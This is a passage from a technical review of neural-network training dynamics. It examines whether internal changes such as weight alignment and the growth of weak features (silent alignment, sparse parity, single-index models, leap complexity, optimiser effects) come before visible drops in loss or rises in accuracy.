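Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its single output is positive and "no" when it is negative. The loss, unlike the answer, also depends on the output's size. If the weights point along β, an output of 0.000001 × β·x has the same sign as β·x, so the classifier is right every time even though its loss has barely changed.

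In the one-unit network, alignment leads the loss by much more than it leads accuracy. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, two linear rules at an angle of θ degrees give different answers on a share θ/180 of them. The network is therefore right on 75% of inputs at the start, 89% at time 1 and 96% at time 2, when the loss is still at 99% of its initial value. If we count alignment as complete when the angle falls below 20°, it is complete at time 1.0. The loss halves at time 4.2, which is 3.2 later, while accuracy passes 90% at time 1.1, only 0.1 later. Accuracy depends only on the angle here, so the 0.1 lead arises only because 90% accuracy corresponds to a threshold of 18° instead of 20°.

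The same reasoning applies to some nonlinear classifiers. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) includes an example with 50 hidden units and two-dimensional data. While the weights were still small, the units that stayed active lined up with either the positive or the negative class. Their weights grew and the loss fell only later. If each unit responds to only one class and pushes the output toward that class, the output already has the right sign.

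Other output measures besides accuracy also change early. In the one-unit example, the correlation between the network's outputs and the right answers is the cosine of the angle, which reaches 0.94 by time 1. Martin and colleagues measured alignment in the product of the two weight matrices, which anyone could calculate from precise enough measurements of the outputs. So in linear networks, silent alignment can be detected from the outputs, though not from the loss. That is a serious objection for a yes-or-no classifier. It may be a minor one where the size of the output matters, as in predicting a price, because a network that outputs 0.000001 for every input is useless until its weights grow.

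Still, accuracy doesn't always rise early. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, 60% of the examples are positive, and the output includes a trainable constant. The constant quickly moves towards the average label, 0.2. An aligned signal of size 0.001 is too small to make the output negative, so the classifier labels every example positive and is right 60% of the time. With ε = 0.01 and s = 1, the signal reaches 0.2 only at about time 3.9, close to when the loss halves. In this case, the weights would align well before the loss falls or the accuracy rises.

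Networks with several outputs have a similar complication, because the top answer depends on the relative sizes of the modes as well as their directions. For example, Gusev and colleagues found that accuracy in linear networks can rise, collapse and recover. A classifier with many classes may therefore reach high accuracy twice, once during the plateau and once after it, and how far the internal change precedes accuracy depends on which of these times counts as t_out.

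## Do nonlinear and deeper networks show the same lead?

Small weights also turn before they grow in many nonlinear and deeper networks, so the internal change still comes before the loss falls. The lead depends on how many small weights the signal passes through in a row. With two, shrinking the initial weights moves the fractional lead towards 1, as in a two-layer linear network. With three or more, shrinking them slows turning as much as growth, so the fractional lead approaches a constant below 1.

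### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a theory of two-layer networks that start from small random weights and train on squared error. They treat a hidden unit and all its incoming and outgoing weights as one object, a *neuron*, and write θ for the list of those weights. The unit may be nonlinear, as long as it outputs zero for an input of zero. (They write α for the initialisation scale ε.)

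A neuron is *dormant* while its weights are too small to affect the network's output noticeably, and *active* once they are large enough to do so. All neurons start dormant. On a plateau, the active neurons have reduced the loss as far as they can without the dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero. This is the nonlinear version of the partly learned solutions in a linear network, where some modes are fully learned and the rest have almost no weight.

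Dormant neurons don't affect each other, because none of them changes the output enough to matter. Each responds only to the residual r(x), which is the right answer for x minus the output of the active neurons. The *utility* of a dormant neuron measures how well its own output f(x; θ) matches the residual:

U(θ) = average over x of f(x; θ) · r(x)

In the one-unit linear network of the last section, U = sap, where a is the output weight and p is the part of the incoming weights along the task direction β.

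When a neuron's weights are near zero, multiplying them all by c multiplies its utility by c^κ. κ is 2 for a linear or ReLU unit, whose output contains one incoming weight times one outgoing weight, and 3 for a unit that squares its input.

Now split θ into its length n and its direction θ̄ = θ/n. With time in units of τ, gradient flow gives

dθ̄/dt = n^(κ−2) P∇U(θ̄)

dn/dt = κ n^(κ−1) U(θ̄)

Here P removes the part of the gradient that would only change the length. A neuron turns towards directions with higher utility, and the higher its utility, the faster it grows. The second equation has one more factor of n than the first, so when n = 0.01 the direction changes roughly a hundred times as fast as the length.

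A neuron becomes active when n reaches about 1. Solving the second equation for that moment, the *jump time*, gives a condition on the utility that the neuron has accumulated since it started at length n₀:

∫ κU(θ̄) dt = ln(1/n₀) if κ = 2

∫ κU(θ̄) dt = (n₀^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ > 2

In the linear example, the highest utility for a neuron of length 1 is s/2. A neuron that pointed the right way from the start would therefore jump at about ln(1/ε)/s, which matches the switch-on time that Martin and colleagues proved.

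The full theory is an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step produces the plateaus. Every dormant neuron turns in the direction that increases its own utility, while the active neurons stay fixed. The algorithm tracks each neuron's accumulated utility, and the first neuron to meet the condition above becomes active. The second step produces the drops, as the active neurons jointly minimise the loss until it stops falling. Their new output changes the residual, which changes the utilities. The remaining dormant neurons start the next round with the directions and lengths they had reached. An active neuron can also shrink back to dormancy.

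An experimenter could compute the utility during a plateau, as with the alignment score. For κ = 2, the equations imply that the time remaining before the jump is ln(1/n)/(2U) for a neuron with steady utility. In the one-unit example with s = 1 and all weights starting at 0.01, this formula predicts a jump at time 6.1 when applied at time 0, and at the correct time of 4.3 when applied at time 2. The first prediction is too late because the neuron has not yet turned and its utility is still rising.

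### How well the algorithm matches real training

Kunin and colleagues proved that the algorithm is correct for one class of networks, two-layer diagonal linear networks. As ε goes to zero, it gives the same saddle points and jump times as an earlier algorithm, which Pesme and Flammarion had already proved describes gradient flow.

The evidence for other networks comes from simulations, in which the algorithm closely matched the training of fully connected linear networks, including some with correlated inputs. It also matched the training of a simplified transformer with linear attention, which had to learn regression from examples in its input. The transformer's attention heads learned the directions in which the inputs vary most, in order from most variation to least.

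The nonlinear test was modular addition of the numbers 0 to 19, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The network had 18 neurons that square their inputs. Each number a was represented by a fixed list x of 20 values, shifted by a places, and the right answer for a + b was the same list shifted by a + b places. Any such list is a sum of cosine waves, each with a coefficient that gives its size.

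For this task, Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when its weights follow the largest wave in x, with no other local peaks. Once a group of neurons has learned that wave, the utility for the remaining neurons has the same form with that wave removed. The network should therefore learn the waves in order, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. The proof simplifies the algorithm by letting a whole group of neurons become active together.

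In the simulation, x contained three waves, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts a loss of 6.56 on the first plateau, 1.56 on the second and 0.31 on the third, and the network learned the waves in the predicted order. For neurons of the same starting length, halving the coefficient makes the predicted minimum wait eight times as long.

The result has limited bearing on grokking. The network trained on all 400 possible sums, so there was no test set. Many experiments on modular addition also represent each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. All the waves in such a list have equal coefficients, so the theory can't rank them.

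### How the lead depends on κ

The equations for direction and length also determine how the lead changes with ε. The derivation below uses those equations, but Kunin and colleagues do not state its result.

Suppose we time training with a different clock, m, which advances by n^(κ−2) for each unit of ordinary time. On this clock the equations become

dθ̄/dm = P∇U(θ̄)

d(ln n)/dm = κU(θ̄)

The first equation no longer contains n, so the clock time a neuron takes to align does not depend on ε. During that time, its length grows by a fixed factor C, from about ε to Cε.

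If κ = 2, the new clock is ordinary time. The alignment time doesn't depend on ε, and growing from Cε to 1 takes a further ln(1/(Cε))/(2U), where U is the utility after alignment. As ε shrinks, the growth time increases without limit, so the fractional lead tends to 1.

If κ > 2, converting back to ordinary time multiplies the alignment time by something proportional to ε^(2−κ). The growth time is also proportional to ε^(2−κ). Write them as Aε^(2−κ) and Bε^(2−κ), where A and B depend on the starting direction and on how strictly we define alignment. The fractional lead then tends to

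B/(A + B)

which is below 1 and doesn't depend on ε.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) derived the same pair of equations for these networks. Near zero, the output of a network with L layers scales as the L-th power of its weights, so L replaces κ, and θ contains all the network's weights. They also rescaled time and found that the rescaled time needed for alignment doesn't depend on the initial scale.

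The derivation also agrees with what Atanasov and colleagues reported for deep linear networks. They found that the time to align and the time until the loss drops scale with ε in the same way, but can still be far enough apart for silent alignment to occur. A constant fractional lead fits both observations.

We can calculate the constant for a simple case. Take the one-unit linear network and add more layers, each with a single weight. The incoming weights have a part p along β and a perpendicular part, and every weight starts at ε. During the plateau, p and the weights in the later layers stay equal and grow together, while the perpendicular part stays at ε. For L > 2 layers, the angle between the incoming weights and β then follows

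tan(angle) = (1 − t/t*)^(1/(L−2))

where t* = 1/((L−2)sε^(L−2)) is almost exactly when the network learns the mode. With three layers, the tangent falls in a straight line and reaches zero just as the loss drops.

The table uses s = 1 and counts the weights as aligned when the angle falls below 20°.

| Layers | ε | Aligned at | Half strength at | Fractional lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.78 |
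| 2 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 64 | 99 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 636 | 999 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4,338 | 5,000 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 434,000 | 500,000 | 0.13 |

The constant is sensitive to how alignment is defined. With a threshold of 3° instead of 20°, the fractional lead for three layers drops from 0.36 to 0.05. Starting with smaller weights could make up for a strict threshold in a two-layer network, but not in a three-layer one.

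More inputs also reduce the lead. If the three-layer chain had 784 inputs, the fractional lead at 20° would be only about 0.01. Such a small lead seems hard to reconcile with the silent alignment that Atanasov and colleagues found in an eight-layer Wide-ResNet. The difference may arise because the signal in that network passed through few small weights in a row. Its first layer started with large weights, and its skip connections let the signal bypass other layers.

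In absolute terms, though, the lead in deep networks is long and easy to distinguish from a gap between two thresholds on one curve. In the three-layer chain, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the lead from 36 to 363, while the time for the mode to grow from a tenth of its strength to half stays at about 1.2. The earlier test of shrinking the initial weights therefore still works for κ > 2.

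The value of κ also affects how accurate predicted jump times are. For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues calculated the jump time by assuming that neurons align instantly, which makes it a lower bound. The error from this assumption becomes negligible as ε shrinks if κ = 2, but remains a fixed fraction of the time before the jump if κ = 3, as in modular addition. In the three-layer chain, the same assumption would put the jump about 13% too early however small the weights.

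All these leads are measured against the loss. On the first plateau, a classifier's accuracy can rise as soon as its weights align, as in two-layer linear networks. On later plateaus, alignment should come before changes in both loss and accuracy. By then the active neurons produce outputs of ordinary size, so a dormant neuron that contributes 0.0001 can't change the top answer unless there is nearly a tie.

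### Escape from the first plateau in deep nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, showed that the length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start small, whatever the total depth. Their networks have a single output and smooth hidden units, such as tanh, which behave almost linearly near zero. The first r layers start at scale ε and the others at ordinary scale. As ε shrinks, the time to leave the first plateau is proportional to

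1/Γ if r = 1

ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2

ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r ≥ 3

When every layer starts small, r equals the depth, and these rates match those Jacot and colleagues found for linear networks. Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the input multiplied by the right answer, which we can compute from the training data.

During the plateau, a nonlinear network of this kind acts almost like a linear one, so its response to inputs has a direction. The theory also bounds the network's misalignment, which is the share of that response that doesn't point along E[yx]. This share is at most of order ε/ρ, plus a small error, where ρ is how strongly the first layer passes on the signal. At the start ρ is about ε, so by the time ρ has grown tenfold, the misalignment has fallen to roughly a tenth.

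This gives a second way to calculate the lead. If r = 2, the time for tenfold growth doesn't depend on ε, while the escape time grows as ln(1/ε), so the fractional lead tends to 1. If r ≥ 3, tenfold growth takes a fixed share of the escape time. This is the same result as before, with the number of small layers replacing κ. So a six-layer network should have a fractional lead near 1 if only its first two layers start very small. If all six layers start very small, the chain calculation gives a fractional lead below 0.02. Comparing two such networks would be a fairly direct test of the theory.

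Rawal and DeWeese tested the escape times but not the lead. For each r from 1 to 6, they fitted one constant at the smallest value of ε and then predicted the escape times at the other values. The predictions closely matched the results. They were also close for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, including when the targets came from the class labels.

The growing signal doesn't separate the parts of a complicated target. Suppose the target is the sum of two equally strong nonlinear units, each of which responds to its own input direction, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. Γ is then proportional to the length of the sum of the two directions. If the angle between them increases from 90° to 150°, that length falls from 1.41 to 0.52, and the plateau lasts 2.7 times as long, even though each unit is as strong as before. When the network leaves the plateau, it learns both units together,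 in proportions set in advance by the data. An alignment signal on this plateau would therefore indicate a coming joint improvement, but not which unit the network will fit well later.

The theory covers only the first escape, and only when Γ is above zero. If the right answer depends only on the square of an input that is symmetric around zero, E[yx] is zero and the formula gives no escape time.

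ReLU units don't become linear near zero, so they need a separate analysis. Bantzis and colleagues proved that in the fastest direction in which a deep ReLU network can escape the saddle point at the origin, the later weight matrices are close to rank one, meaning one mode dominates each. After the first escape in a six-layer network trained on MNIST, a single dominant mode emerged in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six. A second appeared towards the end of training. Bantzis and colleagues describe the dominant mode after the loss had dropped, so this run isn't evidence that the internal change came first.

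Testing whether every layer becomes rank one would also miss the internal change in some networks. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points on a circle and alternating labels, where the fastest escape for a three-layer network uses a first layer of rank two. Its speed is 0.5, compared with 0.414 for the best rank-one escape. Wider networks were more likely to find the faster escape.

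Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) cover more architectures. As Rawal and DeWeese summarise their account, linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks learn in stages because they move between *invariant manifolds*, which are sets of weights that gradient flow can't leave once it is exactly on them. For example, if all of a neuron's weights are exactly zero, they stay zero. A network that starts very close to such a set takes a long time to move away from it. This explains why stages are so common, but it doesn't by itself predict how long a lead lasts.

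### How the optimiser changes the order and the lead

Everything so far assumes gradient descent, in which a weak gradient produces a small step. With Muon, an optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, step size depends much less on gradient strength. Muon splits the update for each weight matrix into modes, as in a singular value decomposition, and sets all their strengths to about 1. A direction with a gradient of 4 then moves no faster than one with a gradient of 1.

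Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared gradient descent with a simplified Muon in two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learned the strongest modes first, as usual, but simplified Muon learned all of them at the same speed, so the weakest finished first. In an aligned network, each unlearned mode's weights grow at a constant rate c, and its size is

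u = (ε + ct)²

until it reaches s. Modes of strength 4 and 1 are therefore complete at about 2/c and 1/c, and before 1/c they are the same size. The wait barely depends on ε, because the growth rate no longer shrinks with the weights.

Without the slow escape there is no long plateau, but the weights may still turn first. In the one-unit network with s = 1, simplified Muon moves the incoming weights straight along β at a constant speed. With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, they are within 20° of β at time 0.017, and the mode reaches half strength at 0.70. The fractional lead is 0.98, but the loss has fallen by 1% at time 0.06, so it hardly stays flat long enough for the change to be noticed. This calculation covers only one mode. With several modes, Muon should not amplify one direction more than another, so the weights might not separate the modes before the loss falls.

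These results describe full-batch training, where every step uses the whole dataset. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found in *From Parallel to Sequential* that noise from small batches can bring back the order. Muon in effect keeps the sign of each mode's gradient and discards its size. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sign is often wrong, especially for weak gradients. With gradients of 4 and 1 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 10, the average signs are 0.31 and 0.08, a ratio of nearly 4. With a standard deviation of 0.1, both averages are 1.

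For an aligned two-layer linear network with strong noise, they derived

du/dt = √u (s − u)

after rescaling time. (They write θ for u and λ for s.) Gradient descent has u in place of √u. The square root makes growth near zero much faster, so a mode that starts near zero reaches half strength at about 1.8/√s, however small ε is. Strong modes come first again, but a mode of strength 4 is only twice as fast as a mode of strength 1. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that this equation lacks the pronounced delays in their own simulations, and suggest that their model of the noise may be too simple. The equation also assumes aligned weights from the start, as Saxe and colleagues did, so it can't show whether alignment comes first.

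The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Jacobs and Burkholz used Muon to train an image transformer and a language model with 162 million parameters, then measured the effective rank of the weights, which is roughly the number of modes that matter. Smaller batches gave lower ranks, as expected if training favoured the strongest modes. In the language model, though, making batches four times larger at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. The measurements also come from the end of training, so they don't show what the networks learned first.

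Small batches don't always restore the order, either. Dragutinović and colleagues used small batches to train an image network on handwritten digits, each with an extra bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. With ordinary gradient descent, the network relied only on the digit's shape for much of early training. With Muon, it began to use the pixel sooner, alongside the shape. The two papers are compatible if the noise in that experiment was too weak relative to the gradients to restore the order, but neither paper measured this.

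Less drastic optimisers may preserve the lead. Atanasov and colleagues still found silent alignment when they trained their Wide-ResNet with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

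## How does a weak feature grow while accuracy stays at chance?

A weak feature grows because training pushes its weights in the same direction step after step, while the pushes on other weights mostly cancel out. Accuracy stays at chance until the feature is strong enough to outweigh the irrelevant parts of the network's output, which can take nearly the whole training run. The standard example is the *sparse parity* task, which *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used to look for progress behind flat training curves.

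### A task with no partial credit

Each input is a random string of n signs, +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of k of them, and the network has to learn which k.

Suppose n = 6 and the relevant positions are 1, 3 and 4. For the string (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1), the right answer is (+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1. Answering with the product of positions 1 and 3 alone would be right on exactly half of the 64 possible strings, because position 4 flips the answer half the time. Of the 20 ways to choose three positions out of six, the 19 wrong ones all score 50%, even those that include two of the right positions, such as 1, 3 and 5.

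In principle, about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the relevant positions. But a method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs on the order of n^k such averages. Learning may be difficult even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped network for the parity of all n inputs that has no bad minima of minimum norm, but may still be difficult to train from a point where it has "halfway" learned the parity.

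Ordinary networks can learn small cases. Barak and colleagues tried 15 configurations, mostly two-layer networks and single neurons with unusual activation functions, on tasks with up to 30 inputs, up to four of them relevant. For every combination of settings, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy with at least one learning rate. In most configurations, the error stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped rapidly.

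### The Fourier gap

Even at the start of training, the gradient contains weak information about which inputs matter. Suppose a single ReLU unit, whose weights all start at 1, is trained to raise the average of y times its output, where y is the right answer. The unit is initially active when its inputs sum to a positive number. The initial gradient for weight i is the average of y·xᵢ, counting only the examples that activate the unit.

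If input i is relevant, xᵢ occurs twice in y·xᵢ and cancels, which leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If input i is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 inputs. The sign of the sum correlates more strongly with the product of fewer inputs, so the relevant weights get a larger gradient.

In general, let g(x) be the slope of a neuron's activation function at input x (here 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise), and let ĝ(A) be the average of g(x) times the product of the inputs in a set A. If S is the set of relevant inputs, g has a *Fourier gap* of γ at S when

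|ĝ(S without one member)| ≥ |ĝ(S plus one other input)| + γ

for every choice of the input removed or added. For the ReLU unit above, with n odd and k even, Barak and colleagues proved a gap of order n^(−(k−1)/2).

With n = 101 and k = 4, the average push is about 0.0004 on each relevant weight and 0.000012 on each irrelevant one. A single example gives a push of −1, 0 or +1, so noise hides this difference at first. The accumulated push grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the accumulated noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the relevant weights eventually stand out. After about 3 million examples, the noise in the average is as small as the average push on a relevant weight.

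Barak and colleagues prove that the gap alone is enough to train a two-layer ReLU network if each batch contains on the order of n^k examples and the initial weights are ±1. In the proof, the first step picks out the relevant inputs, and all later steps train only the second layer. The experiments succeeded without either condition, some with only one example per batch. For small n, numerical checks found gaps of similar size with other random initial weights, but there is no general proof.

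### A case we can solve

Barak and colleagues designed a simpler network, the *disjoint-PolyNet*, to follow the growth until accuracy is high. It splits the n inputs into k blocks of size n′ = n/k, each containing exactly one relevant input. The network computes a weighted sum in each block, multiplies the k sums together, and outputs the sign of the product.

Training again raises the average of y times the output. The average push on an irrelevant weight is zero. The push on a relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other k − 1 blocks. If every weight starts at 1, the relevant weights stay equal, and under gradient flow each obeys

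dw/dt = w^(k−1)

while the irrelevant weights stay at 1. For k > 2 the solution is

w(t) = (1 − (k−2)t)^(−1/(k−2))

The weight goes to infinity at time 1/(k−2), because this loss always rewards larger outputs, and the error goes to zero. Rearranging the solution gives the share of the total time that passes before the weight reaches size w:

share = 1 − w^(2−k)

Accuracy depends on how w compares with the irrelevant inputs in the same block. Their sum is a random number with a typical size of √n′, so while w is much smaller than that, the sign of the block is almost random. The chance that the irrelevant sum is smaller than w is about

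q = erf(w/√(2n′))

where erf is the error function from statistics. Because one random block is enough to randomise the whole product,

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½q^k

Accuracy therefore rises above chance only when w is of order √n′. Reaching w = √n′ takes a fraction 1 − n′^(1−k/2) of the time, which for n′ = 100 is 90% if k = 3 and 99% if k = 4. The table shows both cases, and its second column gives the angle between a block's weights and the relevant input.

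| w | Angle | Time used, k = 3 | Accuracy, k = 3 | Time used, k = 4 | Accuracy, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84° | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 79° | 50% | 50.2% | 75% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 63° | 80% | 52.8% | 96% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 45° | 90% | 65.9% | 99% | 60.9% |
| 20 | 26° | 95% | 93.5% | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| 30 | 18° | 97% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The *plateau theorem* of Barak and colleagues covers the general case. For k ≥ 3, let T(e) be the time at which the error falls to e. Then

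T(0.49)/T(0) ≥ 1 − O(n′^(1−k/2))

so with large blocks, the network spends almost all its training time at 51% accuracy or worse. The constant hidden in the O matters for small blocks. In the example, accuracy passes 51% after about 71% of the time for k = 3 and 96% for k = 4. The theorem also holds, up to logarithmic factors, for normally distributed initial weights, as long as the product of the relevant weights starts out positive.

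### How long the lead is

If we date the internal change to when the relevant weights double and the output change to when accuracy reaches 90%, the fractional lead is 0.47 for k = 3 and 0.25 for k = 4. As the blocks get larger, the fractional lead tends to 2^(2−k), so each extra relevant input halves it.

Unlike in silent alignment, the weights point in the wrong direction for most of the run. When the relevant weights have doubled, each block is still 79° from the right direction, so accuracy is still at chance. The internal change therefore comes before the rise in accuracy only if the internal measure responds to partial growth. With the 20° threshold used earlier for alignment, the internal change would come at w ≈ 27, when accuracy is already about 99%.

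In this network w determines accuracy, so the lead is once again a gap between two thresholds on one curve. The lead is useful because the early part of the curve is hard to detect from the network's outputs, while anyone who knows which weights to look at can read w directly. For k = 4, accuracy is about 50.03% when the weights have doubled, and it would take about 2.5 million test examples for that excess over chance to match the sampling error. Averaging y times the output would be more efficient but would still take over 400,000 examples.

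Someone who can measure the relevant weight, w, can also predict when the network will finish learning. For k = 3, 1/w falls linearly with time and reaches zero when learning is complete. A weight of 1.25 at time 0.2 and 2 at time 0.5 correctly predicts a finish at time 1, even though accuracy at time 0.5 is still 50.2%. In a real task, nobody knows in advance which weights are relevant.

### Evidence against random search

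Random search doesn't appear to explain the growth. If training wandered at random until it found the right inputs, some runs would succeed early, because a program that keeps trying random sets of k inputs is more likely to finish on its first try than on any particular later one. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start.

The initial weights also mattered more than the random choice of examples. Runs with the same initial weights but different batches had similar loss curves and finished at similar times. On three tasks with k = 3, Barak and colleagues widened the network to as many as 3 million hidden units, and the training time levelled off. A random search should keep getting faster with more neurons, because each could search separately.

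None of this requires looking inside the network. For that, they tracked the largest movement of any weight since the start:

ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

This measure rose during the plateau, and its growth was clearly different from what random movement would produce. It is sensitive because it subtracts the initial weights. In the PolyNet example, the relevant weights are a small part of each block for most of the run, but they are the only weights that move, so ρ = w − 1 from the beginning. Computing ρ doesn't require knowing which inputs matter, so it could serve as a warning on a new task. But Barak and colleagues didn't measure how early the warning would come. In networks trained on small batches, random movement of the irrelevant weights should make the warning come later.

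They also point out that some progress measures are trivial. If a program checks every possible set of inputs in a fixed order, the number of steps so far helps predict when it will finish, but nothing has grown inside it. The evidence for gradual growth comes from ρ and the other experiments together.

Results from a different optimiser fit the same explanation. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a training rule that, somewhat like Muon, evens out the strengths of the gradient's directions. If a plateau occurs because a weak direction grows slowly, strengthening that direction should shorten the plateau. On sparse parity tasks with up to 400 inputs, test error fell within a few passes through the data under this rule, but had a long plateau under ordinary gradient descent. Because these plateaus were in test error, as in grokking, the result doesn't rule out causes of the delay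 other than slow feature growth.

Accuracy does not stay at chance early in training for every network. Barak and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units that raise their input to the power k, and with large batches the error fell steadily from the start. ReLU networks still had plateaus at every batch size. It is an open question why the activation function makes this difference.

### Search phases in single-index models

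The same growth law appears in tasks where the useful feature is a direction instead of a set of inputs. In a *single-index model*, the right answer is f(v·x), where x is a list of n random inputs and v is an unknown direction. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied a learner that knows f, sees each example once, and adjusts a single vector of length 1 to find v. (They write N for n.)

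Let m be the cosine of the angle between the learner's vector and v. A random start gives m a size of about 1/√n. Near m = 0, the average loss is a constant minus a multiple of m^k, plus higher powers, and k is the task's *information exponent*. Without the noise from individual examples, m would grow as

dm/dt ∝ m^(k−1)

which has the same form as the PolyNet equation. For normally distributed inputs, k is 1 for f(z) = z³ and 2 for z². For z³ − 3z it is 3, because subtracting 3z removes all the correlation between the answer and z.

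Ben Arous and colleagues divide training into a *search phase*, in which m grows from 1/√n to a fixed size such as 0.1, and a *descent phase*, in which it approaches 1. Noise forces the learner to take small steps, so the search is longer than it would be under the equation alone. Up to logarithmic factors, the search needs about n examples for k = 1 or 2, and n^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. The descent needs about n examples for any k. For k ≥ 2, the search uses almost all the data when n is large.

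In simulations with n = 3,000, the learner needed tens of thousands of examples per input to learn z³ − 3z from a random start, and it used almost all of them in the search. When it started at m = 0.5 with 500 examples per input available, it converged rapidly.

The loss barely falls while m is small. For z³ − 3z, it has completed a fraction m³ of its total drop, which is only 0.1% at m = 0.1. In the noise-free equation with n = 3,000, m reaches 0.1 after about five sixths of the time the loss takes to halve, a fractional lead of about 0.16.

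Noise makes such a lead less dependable. The runs of Ben Arous and colleagues took very different paths through the search phase and stayed close to the noise-free curve only in the descent. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a related limit for ordinary training that uses one example at a time and doesn't fix the length of the weights. For a long time, a network's alignment with the relevant directions stays about as small as a random walk would make it. Escaping this stage takes at least n^(k−1) examples for k ≥ 2, up to logarithmic factors. A small steady drift could still exist within those limits, but would be hard to detect in a single run.

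*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Dai and Bruna, 2026) analyses a network whose first layer learns a direction within patches of the input and whose second layer learns a direction across patches. Early in training, the alignment of each layer grows at a rate proportional to the alignment of the other. Both become large at about the same time, after roughly n log² n examples, where n is the patch size, so neither layer's alignment is an early sign of the other's. The result covers only tasks with an information exponent of 1, and in the paper's simulations the network failed to learn tasks with higher exponents.

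The length of the search also depends on how training uses its data. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, note that reusing examples can replace the information exponent with a smaller one, the *generative exponent*, which is the lowest exponent one can get by first applying some function to the answers. For example, cubing the answers to z³ − 3z makes them correlate with z, which lowers the exponent from 3 to 1. This can't help with parity, because any function of an answer that is always ±1 is that answer rescaled and shifted. For a task much like z², *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that full-batch training needs only a fixed number of examples per input and leaves the search phase within about (log n)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. An internal lead measured when every example is new may therefore not carry over to training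 on a fixed dataset.

### Leap complexity

Parity is hard because the network has to find all k inputs at once. Simpler terms in the same task can act as stepping stones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the *leap*. For inputs of ±1, write the target as a sum of products of inputs, and let S₁, S₂, … be the sets of inputs in those products. Then

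Leap = min over orderings of maxᵢ |Sᵢ without S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁|

The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product brings in when the products are added one at a time, in the order that keeps this number smallest. The target z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 4. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 1, since each product adds one new input.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap L on n inputs takes about n^max(L−1, 1) steps to learn. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with n = 100 the four-way product alone would take a million steps and the staircase would take 100. They proved a version of this for certain targets with normally distributed inputs, in two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with bounded weights. In one simulation with 100 inputs of ±1, the successive products added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs, and the test error fell in four stages. Learning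 each product took roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps.

In the linear networks described earlier, the time needed to learn a weak mode didn't depend on the strong mode. In a staircase function, learning z₂ does depend on z₁, because a network that has learned z₁ gets a much stronger signal about z₂ from the product z₁z₂. Learning z₁ therefore causes the early drop in loss, which is visible in the output, and also helps bring about the later one.

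A probe may find little within a single large leap. Abbe and colleagues considered small two-layer networks learning one product of k inputs. If training of the first layer stops too early by a factor of some power of log n, even the best possible second layer, fitted with unlimited data, explains at most a share (log n)/n^k of the target. A linear probe of the hidden units would fail in the same way. Early in the run, the weights also move by less than their initial size, so even a measure like ρ would have to detect very small changes.

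The end of a plateau can sometimes be predicted without measuring the inside of the network. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) replaces a two-layer network with an equation for a few numbers, whose settings are calculated from the activation function, the initial weights and the variances of the inputs. For quadratic targets, the equation predicts that an input with half the variance takes twice as long to learn, and that the square of one input takes √2 times fewer steps than a product of two equally strong inputs. The learning times of real networks closely matched these predictions, and on low-degree staircases the loss fell at roughly the predicted times.

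However, the equation does not model individual neurons. On the target z₁ + z₁z₂, it predicted the loss well even though different neurons in the real network had clearly specialised. Its predictions were less accurate on other targets, where specialisation mattered more. An accurate prediction of the loss is therefore weak evidence that a theory describes what changes inside the network.

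## Does a general solution form before test accuracy rises?

In grokking, part of a general solution forms well before test accuracy rises, at least in small networks that learn arithmetic and similar tasks. But the solution is still growing when accuracy starts to rise, so the gap between the two depends heavily on whether we date the solution from when it starts growing or when it finishes.

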